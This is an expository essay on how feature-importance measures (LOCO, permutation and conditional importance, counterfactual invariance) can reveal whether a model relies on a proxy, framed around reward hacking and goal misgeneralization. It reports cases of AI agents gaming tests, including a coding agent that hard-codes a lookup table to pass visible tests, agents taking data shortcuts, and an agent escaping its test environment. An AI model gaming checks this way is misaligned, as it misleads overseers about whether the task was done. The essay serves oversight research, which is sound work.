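# Which notion of feature importance detects reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

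## The problem: right outputs for the wrong reason

In statistics and machine learning, feature importance is how much each part of an input matters to a prediction. These parts, called features, may be columns of a table, such as age or income, or less formal properties, such as the length of an essay. Researchers have devised many measures of importance, which don't all track the same thing. A feature may be correlated with an outcome, improve predictions of it, change what a particular program outputs, or cause the outcome in the world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye point out in *Null importance* (2026) that these notions can coincide in simple settings and differ once features depend on one another. A pair of features that nearly always occur together is about the hardest case for telling them apart.

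People who oversee AI systems often encounter right outputs produced for the wrong reason. Suppose designers want a system's decisions to depend on one feature, the *intended cue*, but another feature that they don't want it to track, a *proxy*, accompanied the cue throughout training. A system that follows the proxy gives right outputs for the wrong reason until the two features stop occurring together. Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, two failures that AI safety researchers study, often follow this pattern.

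### Reward hacking: the reward is faulty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it toward behavior that earns more. Designers want the reward to measure the intended task, but it usually measures something related instead. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward while failing the intended task.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. Across all policies (rules for choosing actions), including those that involve chance, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a system can't learn anything from a constant reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds the condition that the reward must first be a reasonable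 stand-in for the true one. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward would produce dreadful behavior, but that arguably isn't hacking, since the negative was never a sensible measure of the task. Papers in this field call such a stand-in a "proxy reward". It is a way of scoring, unlike the proxy described above, which is a feature of the input.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build software from a written specification, showing them one set of tests and holding back another. When asked to write a C compiler, one agent instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, and returned the stored result for any program in the table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that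 passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher.

Reward hacking was common in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven agents prediction tasks on tables of data. Each task had an optional shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. In one task, every row was labelled with its source, such as a user or device. The training data and public test had the same sources, so an agent could look up a source's past values and skip part of the prediction problem. The hidden data came from new sources. Across all tasks, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking, and explicitly telling agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

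Some cases fit the picture of a cue and its proxy less well than others. An agent that escapes its test environment, for example, has done something worse than rely on the wrong feature. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, distinguishes systems that game a training signal from systems that break constraints their designers took for granted, though it notes that the categories overlap.

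### Goal misgeneralization: the reward is right, the goal is open

A reward can also be correct on every training input and still not determine which goal the system learns, because more than one goal would have earned it. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the system learns a wrong goal and competently pursues it outside training.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were accurate, but solving the problem and choosing A earned the same rewards throughout, so no one could tell from the training score which one a model had learned. When the researchers then shuffled the options, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about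 what guessing would give. A copy trained on shuffled options got 67%. Some larger models in the same family still solved the problems after the same training as the first model.

The word "competently" matters in the definition. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order while an expert partner showed the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is plain incompetence. When they swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as ever and followed its partner from one penalty to the next. Its skills carried over to the new situation while its goal, as it turned out, was to follow the partner. (A better-known case is a game-playing agent that kept running to the end of the level after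 researchers had moved the coin it was meant to collect.)

According to Shah and colleagues, reward hacking, which they call specification gaming, comes from incorrect feedback, while goal misgeneralization comes from underspecified feedback. A practical consequence, according to Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, is that reward hacking is already visible in the training distribution, the mix of situations that training draws on, whereas goal misgeneralization shows only when that mix changes. Reward hacking can still be missed, as with the lookup-table compiler, whose hack was plain to anyone who read its code but not to anyone who looked only at its visible test score.

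In practice, the terms are used more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among terms "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking, and the option-A experiment has "reward hacking" in its title although it fits the definition of goal misgeneralization almost perfectly. There is some excuse for this, since the two problems can differ very little. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the feedback is correct and the danger is goal misgeneralization. If training includes code that fools the engineer in some predictable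 way, the feedback itself is wrong, and the best-scoring policy is to imitate the engineer, mistakes included. The model's two possible goals are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the engineer's mistakes occur during training or after it.

The definitions also don't specify how bad the outcome has to be. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) requires low reward in the new environment but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, never formally defines "low". This gap matters little for finding out which cue a model follows.

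### Why a good score can't settle the matter

A model's score depends only on its outputs on the tested inputs. Two models that give the same outputs on those inputs get the same score, even if they would behave differently on other inputs. Testing more inputs of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

Friedl and colleagues formalize this in a small theorem. They call a training environment ambiguous when two goals make the same policies optimal on every training distribution. If the goals diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, then training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design and training method favor) and to accidents such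 as its random starting point. According to Langosco and colleagues, one necessary condition is that some proxy correlates with the intended objective in training and diverges from it later. They consider this a weak condition because complex environments contain many proxies.

With a faulty reward things are worse, because the proxy can earn the higher score.

### Two cues and two models

A very small example shows all of this. Let C be the intended cue and P the proxy. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree with probability *a*. The correct answer is always C. Let X be a model's input, here the pair (C, P), and let f be the model, a function from inputs to outputs. Model C computes f(C, P) = C, and Model P computes f(C, P) = P.

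| C | P | Share of inputs at *a* = 0.99 | Correct answer | Model C outputs | Model P outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 49.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model P is right 99% of the time without using the feature that determines the correct answer. All its errors are in the bottom two rows, where it is always wrong. On a test of 100 random inputs, it has about a 37% chance of a perfect score. On a longer test it would score about 99%, and in a realistic task, where good models also make errors, few people would investigate the missing 1%.

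C and P are *correlated*, which means that knowing one helps in guessing the other. Their correlation coefficient, which is 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one, is 2*a* − 1 here, or 0.98 when *a* = 0.99. If training draws its inputs at the percentages in the table, those percentages are the training distribution. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it, however rarely. At *a* = 0.99, the support contains all four rows. At *a* = 1, it contains only the top two, so no amount of training data includes an input on which the models differ.

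The table can show both failures. If the reward goes to outputs that match C and *a* is 1, the reward is correct but the two models tie, so training that ends with Model P sets up goal misgeneralization. Reward hacking can arise if *a* is 0.99 again and the grader (the process that scores outputs) checks P by mistake. Model P then scores 100% and Model C scores 99%, so the reward favors the wrong model.

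### The overseer's question

Someone responsible for such a system wants to know whether the model's output would change if the proxy changed and the intended cue did not. In the example, that means comparing f(0, 0) with f(0, 1), and f(1, 0) with f(1, 1). Model C gives the same output within each pair, and Model P gives different ones. A fixed model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone would change the model's output.

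This comparison does not involve the agreement rate *a*. Model P relies on P whether the two cues agree always, usually or half the time. At *a* = 1, checking this means looking at inputs outside the support, which is possible in principle because f has a value on all four rows, whether or not they appeared in training.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) states the requirement for non-tabular inputs. Let Z be something that shouldn't affect the prediction, and let X(z) be what the input would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values, except in cases of probability zero. The paper's informal test is to change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and see whether the predicted sentiment changes.

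Mishra and colleagues did much the same with their option-A models. They wrote a prompt offering a harmful option and an honest one, then swapped the positions while keeping the wording. The most susceptible model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was in position A and in none when it was in position B. They note that this is only one prompt, but it shows that the model was following the position rather than preferring harm. In other cases the proxy is much harder to isolate, such as a language model's belief about what its grader wants.

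### Facts about the data and facts about the model

Whether a model relies on P depends on the fitted model, the particular f that came out of training. P's 99% accuracy at predicting the correct answer is a property of the data. It is the same whichever of the two models is running, so it can't be used to tell them apart, and neither can any other quantity computed from C, P and the correct answers alone.

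Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that people have good reasons to want either kind of claim. When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, because that model made the decision. A biologist who fits a model to gene measurements wants to know which genes bear on the disease, and doesn't care about the particular model, since many others might fit as well. The overseer, like the applicant, wants to know what a particular model responds to.

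The term "spurious correlation" is used in more than one way. Veitch and colleagues use it informally for a model's dependence on something that shouldn't matter, while others use it for a pattern in the data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses imaginary restaurant reviews to show that correlation and dependence differ even within the data. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" correlates with praise, but swapping the dish doesn't change a sentence's sentiment. Conversely, if "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in good and bad reviews, neither word correlates with sentiment, but swapping them in a sentence reverses its sentiment. Both examples concern the true sentiment of the text, and whether a classifier relies on the word "pizza" is a separate question.

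Observing the model's outputs on ordinary data isn't enough to answer that question. One such check is whether the outputs vary with the proxy among inputs with the same correct answer. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that passing such independence checks implies nothing about how close a model comes to counterfactual invariance. In the two-cue example at *a* = 1, every input with C = 1 also has P = 1. Model P's outputs can't vary with P within that group because P itself doesn't vary, so Model P passes the check even though it relies only on the proxy.

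## Four meanings of "important": association, predictive value, dependence and causal effect

The check that Model P passed at *a* = 1 tested for association between the model's outputs and the proxy, not for reliance on the proxy. Raskutti and colleagues separate the notions of importance by working out what it would take, under each one, for a feature to have no importance. They call this condition a *null*, after the null hypothesis in statistics, which states what it means for an effect to be absent. A null defines a score of zero but leaves open what a score of 0.3 means. Defining zero still helps a lot, because an overseer mostly wants to know whether a model relies on a proxy at all.

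Let Xⱼ be the feature being assessed, X₋ⱼ all the other features, and Y the response, which is the quantity the features may matter to. The four meanings take up five rows because association comes in two kinds.

| Notion | Xⱼ has zero importance if | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal association | I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0 | Does knowing Xⱼ by itself help in guessing Y? |
| Conditional association | I(Xⱼ; Y ∣ X₋ⱼ) = 0 | Does Xⱼ help someone who already knows the other features? |
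| Predictive value | R₋ⱼ = R | Does the best available predictor get worse without Xⱼ? |
| Functional dependence | f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every x and some function g | Does changing Xⱼ alone ever change the output of f? |
| Causal effect | P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = x)) = P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = x′)) for all x and x′ | Does setting Xⱼ from outside change the distribution of Y? |

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. R is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a chosen class can reach, and R₋ⱼ is the lowest that any of them can reach without Xⱼ. The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means intervening to set a feature to a value, rather than observing that it has that value.

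Functional dependence is reliance as defined above, and its row is the only one without probabilities. Raskutti and colleagues also give a local version, which considers only inputs near a particular x. A feature can have zero local importance at one input and determine the output at another, so a local check on a few inputs doesn't rule out reliance.

### Association with and without the other features

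In the two-cue example, if Y is the correct answer and *a* = 0.99, P's marginal association with Y is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. Its conditional association given C is zero, because C determines the answer.

A feature can also help predict Y without being associated with it on its own. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and Y is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each coin has zero marginal association with Y, but knowing both determines Y. A search that tested features against Y one at a time would discard both coins.

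If a feature is independent of the others, zero conditional association implies zero marginal association. This can fail without independence, as it does for P.

Predictive value usually agrees with conditional association. Raskutti and colleagues prove that one is zero exactly when the other is, provided the class of predictors is rich enough and the loss rewards getting the whole distribution of Y right, rather than only its average. With a narrow class, a feature can have predictive value without conditional association. Let X₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let X₂ and Y both equal X₁². X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known. But a linear predictor can't compute X₁² from X₁, so without X₂ it can do no better than predict the average, 1/3. A proxy can gain predictive value in the same way, by encoding information in a form that suits the kind of model in use.

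### Causal effect is not quite reliance

Causal effect and reliance both involve changing a feature. One difference is that an intervention in the world can also change other features. Suppose the intended cue C is whether a program is correct and the proxy P is whether it passes its tests. Fixing a bug then makes the tests pass, which changes the output of a model that uses only test results. Correctness has a causal effect on this model's output, although the model doesn't rely on it. To test reliance, the overseer changes only the entry for C in the model's input and leaves the entry for P alone.

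The causal null also compares whole distributions, and opposite effects can cancel in them. Flipping one coin in the XOR example always reverses Y, yet Y stays at fifty-fifty overall, so by the formula the coin has no causal effect. (Raskutti and colleagues nevertheless list features of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations. That is right case by case, but it doesn't follow from their definition.)

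Squaring the effects before averaging them prevents the cancellation. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, study a measure that does this. It compares the error of the best possible predictor of Y before and after replacing the feature's value with one from another, randomly chosen case. They prove that the result is an average of squared causal effects on Y if no hidden factor influences both the feature and Y, and if every value of the feature can occur with every combination of the other features' values. The second condition, called positivity, fails for C and P at *a* = 1.

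### When association reveals reliance

Ordinary data can show conditional association, whereas the overseer cares about functional dependence, so it would be convenient if the two had the same zeros. Raskutti and colleagues prove a lemma on when they do. It requires that

- Y is a function of the features, Y = f(X), with no noise;
- f is well-behaved as Xⱼ varies (technically, absolutely continuous);
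- the values of Xⱼ that occur alongside any given values of the other features are spread out, with positive density;
- the other features don't already determine Xⱼ.

They single out the first and last conditions, determinism and non-redundancy, as the key ones.

To prove this, first suppose f ignores Xⱼ. Then the other features determine Y, so Xⱼ adds nothing. Conversely, suppose Xⱼ adds nothing, and hold the other features fixed. Because Y has no noise, if f changed as Xⱼ varied, Y would change too, and Xⱼ would predict that change while the other features would not. This contradicts the assumption, so f is constant over the values of Xⱼ that occur with those fixed values of the other features. For features with only a few possible values, like C and P, the smoothness conditions are unnecessary as long as every combination can occur.

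Determinism is a strong assumption for outcomes in the world, but Y can also be a model's prediction. Raskutti and colleagues use the prediction as Y when they discuss algorithmic fairness. For example, demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex, which is the marginal null with the prediction as Y.

An overseer can do the same by using the model's own output, f(X), as the response, which is then automatically a deterministic function of the features. If the model picks its outputs at random, the probabilities it assigns can serve as the response instead. If the regularity conditions hold, conditional association and reliance can then differ only when features are redundant with one another.

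The two-cue example shows the benefits and limits of this approach. In the table below, associations are in bits, and the last row gives the largest change in output that can result from changing the feature alone.

| Response and measure | C at *a* = 0.99 | P at *a* = 0.99 | C at *a* = 1 | P at *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, marginal association | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, conditional association | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
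| Model P's output, marginal association | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model P's output, conditional association | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Model P's output, functional dependence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At *a* = 0.99, conditional association with the output identifies the feature that Model P relies on. At *a* = 1, it is zero for both features, as it would be for Model C. Only the bottom row has the same values at both agreement rates.

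Model P relies entirely on P, even though the value is only 0.08 bits. The value is small because C and P seldom differ, and it would fall to about 0.01 bits at *a* = 0.999. An overseer with a limited sample could easily mistake it for zero.

When two features are redundant, conditional association can fail to show that a model relies on both. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a model that averages two features, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, on data in which the two are always equal. Each feature has zero conditional association with the output, since the other already determines the output. Yet f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1, so the model relies on x₁, and by symmetry on x₂.

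Even without redundancy, the equivalence holds only on the support of the input distribution. Suppose C and P are continuous, and in training P can fall anywhere within 0.1 of C. A model outputs C when the two are within 0.1 of each other and P otherwise. All the lemma's conditions hold. P has zero conditional association with the output, and the model doesn't depend on P on the support, but it outputs P everywhere else. This is consistent with the lemma, which concludes only that f ignores Xⱼ "almost everywhere" under the distribution of the inputs.

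### Leaving a feature out

The standard measure of predictive value is LOCO, short for "leave out covariates" (a covariate is a feature). Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it using squared error. Let μ(X) be the average of Y given all the features, which is the best possible prediction, and let μ₋ⱼ(X) be the best prediction without Xⱼ. Then

LOCO(Xⱼ) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²],

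where E is the average over the data distribution. This is the extra error that comes from doing without the feature. Both predictions are the best possible given what they may use, so in practice analysts have to fit a second model without Xⱼ.

In a linear model, LOCO is the square of the feature's coefficient multiplied by the variance in the feature that the other features can't predict. As the feature's correlation with the others approaches 1, LOCO goes to zero, however large the coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. They accept the zero as correct, since dropping a duplicated feature doesn't make predictions worse, but they worry that users will take it as evidence that the coefficient is zero too.

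They illustrate the problem with four cases, each concerning the importance of X₁. Let Y = βX₁ + γ(X₂ + X₃ + …) + noise, where there are *d* features, each with variance 1. They compare LOCO with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that here averages the gain in accuracy from adding a feature to each possible set of the other features.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | LOCO of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
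|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | all equal | 0 | β²/*d* |
| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | all equal | 0 | γ²(*d* − 1)²/*d* |

When the features are independent, LOCO and the Shapley value both correctly indicate whether the model gives X₁ any weight. When the features are perfectly dependent, LOCO is zero and the Shapley value is positive whether X₁ has all the weight (case 2) or none (case 4).

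The last entry follows from two properties of Shapley values: they add up to the total explained variance (efficiency), and interchangeable features get equal shares (symmetry). When all the features are equal, the predictable part of Y is γ(*d* − 1)X₁, which has variance γ²(*d* − 1)², so X₁ gets γ²(*d* − 1)²/*d*. The preprint gives γ²*d*² instead, which must be a mistake, since *d* shares of that size would add up to far more than the total.

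With two features and β = γ, cases 2 and 4 produce the same data. In both, X₁ equals X₂ and Y is β times either one, plus noise. Any measure computed from the data must therefore give X₁ the same value in both cases, and the corrected entries do, at β²/2. So the overseer can't learn from the data which feature has the coefficient, even with better statistics.

LOCO can miss features that matter even when they aren't perfectly correlated with other features. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, the response depended on three pairs of nearly identical features, with equal weight on both members of each pair, and twelve further features were noise. The six features that mattered had LOCO scores on about the same scale as those of the noise features.

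### The same score for either model

LOCO(P) = 0, because C still gives the correct answer every time when P is removed. Without C, the best prediction from P is that the answer is 1 with probability *a* when P = 1 and 1 − *a* when P = 0. The expected squared error of that prediction is *a*(1 − *a*), so LOCO(C) = *a*(1 − *a*), or 0.0099 at *a* = 0.99.

Any score computed from only the cues and the correct answers, including these, is the same whether Model C or Model P is deployed. If an overseer of Model P deleted the proxy from the data and retrained, accuracy would rise from 99% to 100%, because the retrained model would use C. That accuracy is no evidence about what the deployed model was doing, so the overseer would be wrong to conclude from it that the proxy didn't matter.

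Statisticians also distinguish facts about the data from facts about the model. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the first population importance and the second algorithmic importance, and say they study the first. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, call them "statistical" and "algorithmic" importance. *Data-level* and *model-level* are plainer names. Marginal and conditional association are data-level when the response is the correct answer and model-level when it is the model's output. LOCO against the correct answer is always data-level.

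The two levels can also disagree on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to distinguish two types of tumor using 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples. The measurements overlapped heavily, and a typical measurement's strongest correlation with any other was 0.72. As the level of the protein beta-catenin varied, the forest's predicted probabilities moved rapidly between zero and one. Yet a test for conditional association found no sign that beta-catenin added information about tumor type beyond the other measurements. A biologist looking for distinctive markers might pass over beta-catenin on this evidence, but someone auditing the forest should not.

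### Taking the correlation out

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose axioms for an importance measure that, unlike LOCO, isn't affected by correlation between features. *Functional dependence* requires a feature's importance to be zero if and only if μ, the best prediction, doesn't depend on the feature. *Freedom from correlation* allows importance to depend on how Y responds to the features, on the distribution of Xⱼ, and on the distribution of the other features, but not on the statistical dependence between Xⱼ and the others. Their third axiom, which they admit is debatable, requires a feature's importance in a linear model to equal its squared coefficient. Shapley values violate the first two axioms, and LOCO in general violates the second.

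The simplest fix is to divide LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. This normalized LOCO equals the squared coefficient in a linear model, though correlation can still distort it in other models. For the two cues, it is 1 for C and 0 for P whenever the agreement rate *a* is below 1, and it is undefined (0/0) at *a* = 1.

A more thorough repair is the decorrelated LOCO that Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, introduced. It is the value LOCO would have had if Xⱼ had been independent of the other features, with Y responding to them just as before. In its normalized form,

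decorrelated LOCO(Xⱼ) = E₀[(μ(X) − μ₀(X₋ⱼ))²] / Var(Xⱼ),

where E₀ is an average over inputs in which Xⱼ and the other features are drawn separately, and μ₀(X₋ⱼ) is the average of μ over values of Xⱼ drawn that way. For C, μ is 0 or 1 and μ₀ is 1/2, so the numerator is 1/4, which is also the variance of C, and the result is 1. For P, μ doesn't change with P, and the result is 0. The agreement rate has dropped out of the formula.

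The correlation between C and P is still a problem when the features are drawn separately. Drawing them this way puts a quarter of the weight on each row of the two-cue table, including the two in which C and P disagree, and estimating μ on those rows requires data from them. At *a* = 0.99 there is one such case in a hundred, and at *a* = 1 there are none. Verdinelli and Wasserman think that in the extreme case the feature's importance can't be estimated, and that it's better to admit this than to report LOCO's zero. That seems right for an overseer too, since it is useful to know that the data are insufficient and dangerous to be told that the importance is zero.

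In less extreme cases, the difficulty causes bias. Where data are sparse, a fitted model has to extrapolate, and its errors affect decorrelated LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a case in which Y was 5W plus noise and another feature was about 3W², so most combinations of the two features never occurred. With 1,000 observations, the estimated importance of W was much too small. Even without sparse regions, any error in the estimate of μ affects decorrelated LOCO in proportion, whereas it affects ordinary LOCO only through its square, which is far smaller when the error is small. The standard correction works worst under strong correlation, which is when anyone would want to use decorrelated LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this trade-off a "Faustian bargain" and recommend normalized LOCO instead.

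Their earlier paper also tries a shortcut, discarding any feature that correlates strongly with the one in question and then computing ordinary LOCO. This would be badly misleading here, because to assess P one would first discard C, and P would then score 0.24 out of a possible 0.25 for predicting an answer that C alone determines.

Du and colleagues instead deliberately spread the credit over correlated features. They reason that if several measurements carry the same signal, someone may want to know about all of them, and they mention diagnosing "proxy behavior" as one use. Their method extends a classical formula for linear models, which in the two-cue example assigns 52% of the predictable variation to C and 48% to P. This split reasonably describes where the signal can be found, but it is the same whichever of the two models is deployed because it describes only the data.

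Decorrelated LOCO is problematic because it requires estimating μ where there are no data. Replacing μ with the deployed model f removes the need for estimation, because f has an output for every input. At *a* = 1, the formula then gives Model P a value of 1 for P and 0 for C. Researchers disagree about whether a model's outputs on inputs that never occur are worth knowing.

### What data-level importance is good for

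Data-level measures are useful before training starts because they can show which cues a model could learn from the training data, but they can't show which cue a trained model learned.

LOCO(C) = *a*(1 − *a*) is the squared error added by predicting as well as possible from the proxy alone. At *a* = 0.99 this is 0.0099, so training hardly penalizes a model for ignoring the intended cue, and at *a* = 1 there is no penalty. If the designers add enough cases in which the cues disagree to lower *a* to 0.9, the penalty rises about ninefold, to 0.09.

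LOCO(P) = 0 is also useful because it means that deleting the proxy and retraining does not reduce accuracy. Du and colleagues consider LOCO well suited to deciding which features to collect or keep. However, it requires a proxy that one can delete.

Data-level measures can also expose a faulty reward. If the designers know the intended cue for certain in some cases, they can use the output that the grader rewards, instead of the correct answer, as the response variable for those cases. If the grader mistakenly checks the proxy P, then P has positive conditional association with the rewarded output, and LOCO gives P the value *a*(1 − *a*) that C had before. This reveals that the reward favors the proxy before anyone trains a model, but the same check gives no warning of goal misgeneralization.

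All this assumes that someone has already thought of P. One way to find candidates is to look for pairs of features where a model can do without either one but not both. *iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) adds the LOCO of two features and subtracts the increase in loss from dropping both. This score is designed to detect interactions, which make it positive. For the two coins in the XOR example, it is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. But the paper points out that the score is strongly negative when two features carry the same useful information, because dropping either one raises the loss only a little and dropping both raises it a lot. For C and P, it is *a*(1 − *a*) + 0 − 1/4 = −(*a* − 1/2)², or −0.24 at *a* = 0.99.

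The score flags the pair, but it would be the same if P were the intended cue and C the proxy, so someone who knows what the system is for has to decide which of the two the model should follow. The score also works poorly when three or more features duplicate one another, because dropping two still leaves a third. For larger groups, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the features most correlated with it one by one, and tracking how the LOCO of the whole group grows.

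Testing every pair requires fitting a great many models. Little and colleagues reduce the computation by training many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features, and comparing those that include a feature with those that don't. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) uses the same approach to handle correlated features. Since many of the small models include a feature without its near-duplicate, a useful feature can be selected even if it is perfectly correlated with another. In a simulation with one useful feature and one correlated noise feature, the method eventually favored the useful one at every level of correlation. It also favored the noise feature at first, but later dropped it when the correlation was 0.7 or lower. Keeping a near-duplicate is a drawback in feature selection, but it helps someone compiling a list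 of proxies to test a model against.

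## Replacing a feature's value: independently of the others, or given them

An overseer who has a list of possible proxies can test a deployed model for each of them without training anything, by replacing the proxy's value in the model's input and seeing how the outputs change. When features are correlated, the result depends heavily on how the new value is chosen. *Marginal replacement* draws it independently of the other features, which breaks the correlation, while *conditional replacement* draws it given the other features, which preserves the correlation. For Model P, which outputs the proxy and ignores the intended cue, the proxy's importance is 0.49 under marginal replacement and exactly 0 under conditional replacement.

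### Shuffling a column

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a fixed model's loss when someone scrambles one feature. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model:

1. Run the model on a set of cases with known answers and record the average loss.
2. Shuffle the column that holds the feature, so that each case gets a value from a randomly chosen case. Leave the other columns and the answers as they were.
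3. Run the same model on the altered cases and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results.

Unlike LOCO, this involves no refitting, so the score describes the model that the overseer actually has. With many cases, shuffling amounts to marginal replacement. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write the score for squared error as

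I(Xⱼ) = E[(Y − f(Xⱼ′, X₋ⱼ))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²],

where Xⱼ′ has the same distribution as Xⱼ but is independent of the answer and of the other features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them and call the ratio "model reliance". A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

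Before any shuffling, Model P errs only when the cues disagree, so its squared error is 1 − *a*, or 0.01 at *a* = 0.99. Shuffling P raises the error to 0.5, because the model's output is then effectively a coin toss. P's importance is therefore 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49, or *a* − 1/2 in general. Shuffling C changes nothing, because Model P doesn't use it. Fisher and colleagues' ratio is 50 for P and 1 for C.

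Scores of this kind depend on how good the proxy is as well as on whether the model uses it. Suppose C and P agree only half the time. Model P still outputs P on every input, but P's importance is zero because shuffling P doesn't change the model's accuracy. If the cues agree less than half the time, P's importance is negative because shuffling improves accuracy. In such cases, an overseer who looked only at accuracy could miss that the model relies completely on a proxy.

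We can fix this by comparing the model's new outputs with its old outputs instead of with the correct answers. The mean squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is twice its variance, so it is convenient to halve the mean squared change. (Gregorutti and colleagues find the same factor of two: if the true relationship is a sum of separate effects and the model has captured it perfectly, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its effect.) Marginal replacement changes P half the time, so half the mean squared change in Model P's output is 0.25, which is the variance of P, regardless of the agreement rate.

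### Shuffling within groups

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed shuffling a feature only among cases that agree on the other features. With two binary cues, the overseer can simply split the cases by the value of C and shuffle P within each group. In the group with C = 1, 99% of the cases have P = 1 both before and after the shuffle.

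With continuous features, few cases have exactly the same values for the other features, so a conditional shuffle has to be approximate. Strobl and colleagues build a grid from the cutpoints at which a tree in the forest splits the other features, then shuffle within each cell. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, fit a second model that predicts the feature from the others. They keep the predicted part of each value and shuffle only the remainder.

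Conditional shuffling leaves Model P's error at 0.01, so the conditional importance of P is exactly zero. The shuffled P agrees with C as often as the real one did, so it predicts the answer just as well. A lemma in *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a feature is independent of the answer once the other features are known, conditional replacement leaves the joint distribution of features and answers unchanged. The loss of *any* fixed model then stays the same. In the two-cue example, C determines the answer, so P's conditional importance is zero for every model and can't be used to tell Model P from Model C.

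C also scores zero, because Model P ignores it. So this measure gives both features zero importance, even though the model is right 99% of the time.

Comparing the model's new output with its old one helps a little. Given C, the old and new values of P are two independent draws, each agreeing with C with probability *a*. They differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), so half the mean squared change is *a*(1 − *a*), or 0.0099. LOCO gives P this same value if the model's output is used as the response. The value is positive, but it is about a twenty-fifth of the marginal figure and approaches zero as *a* approaches 1.

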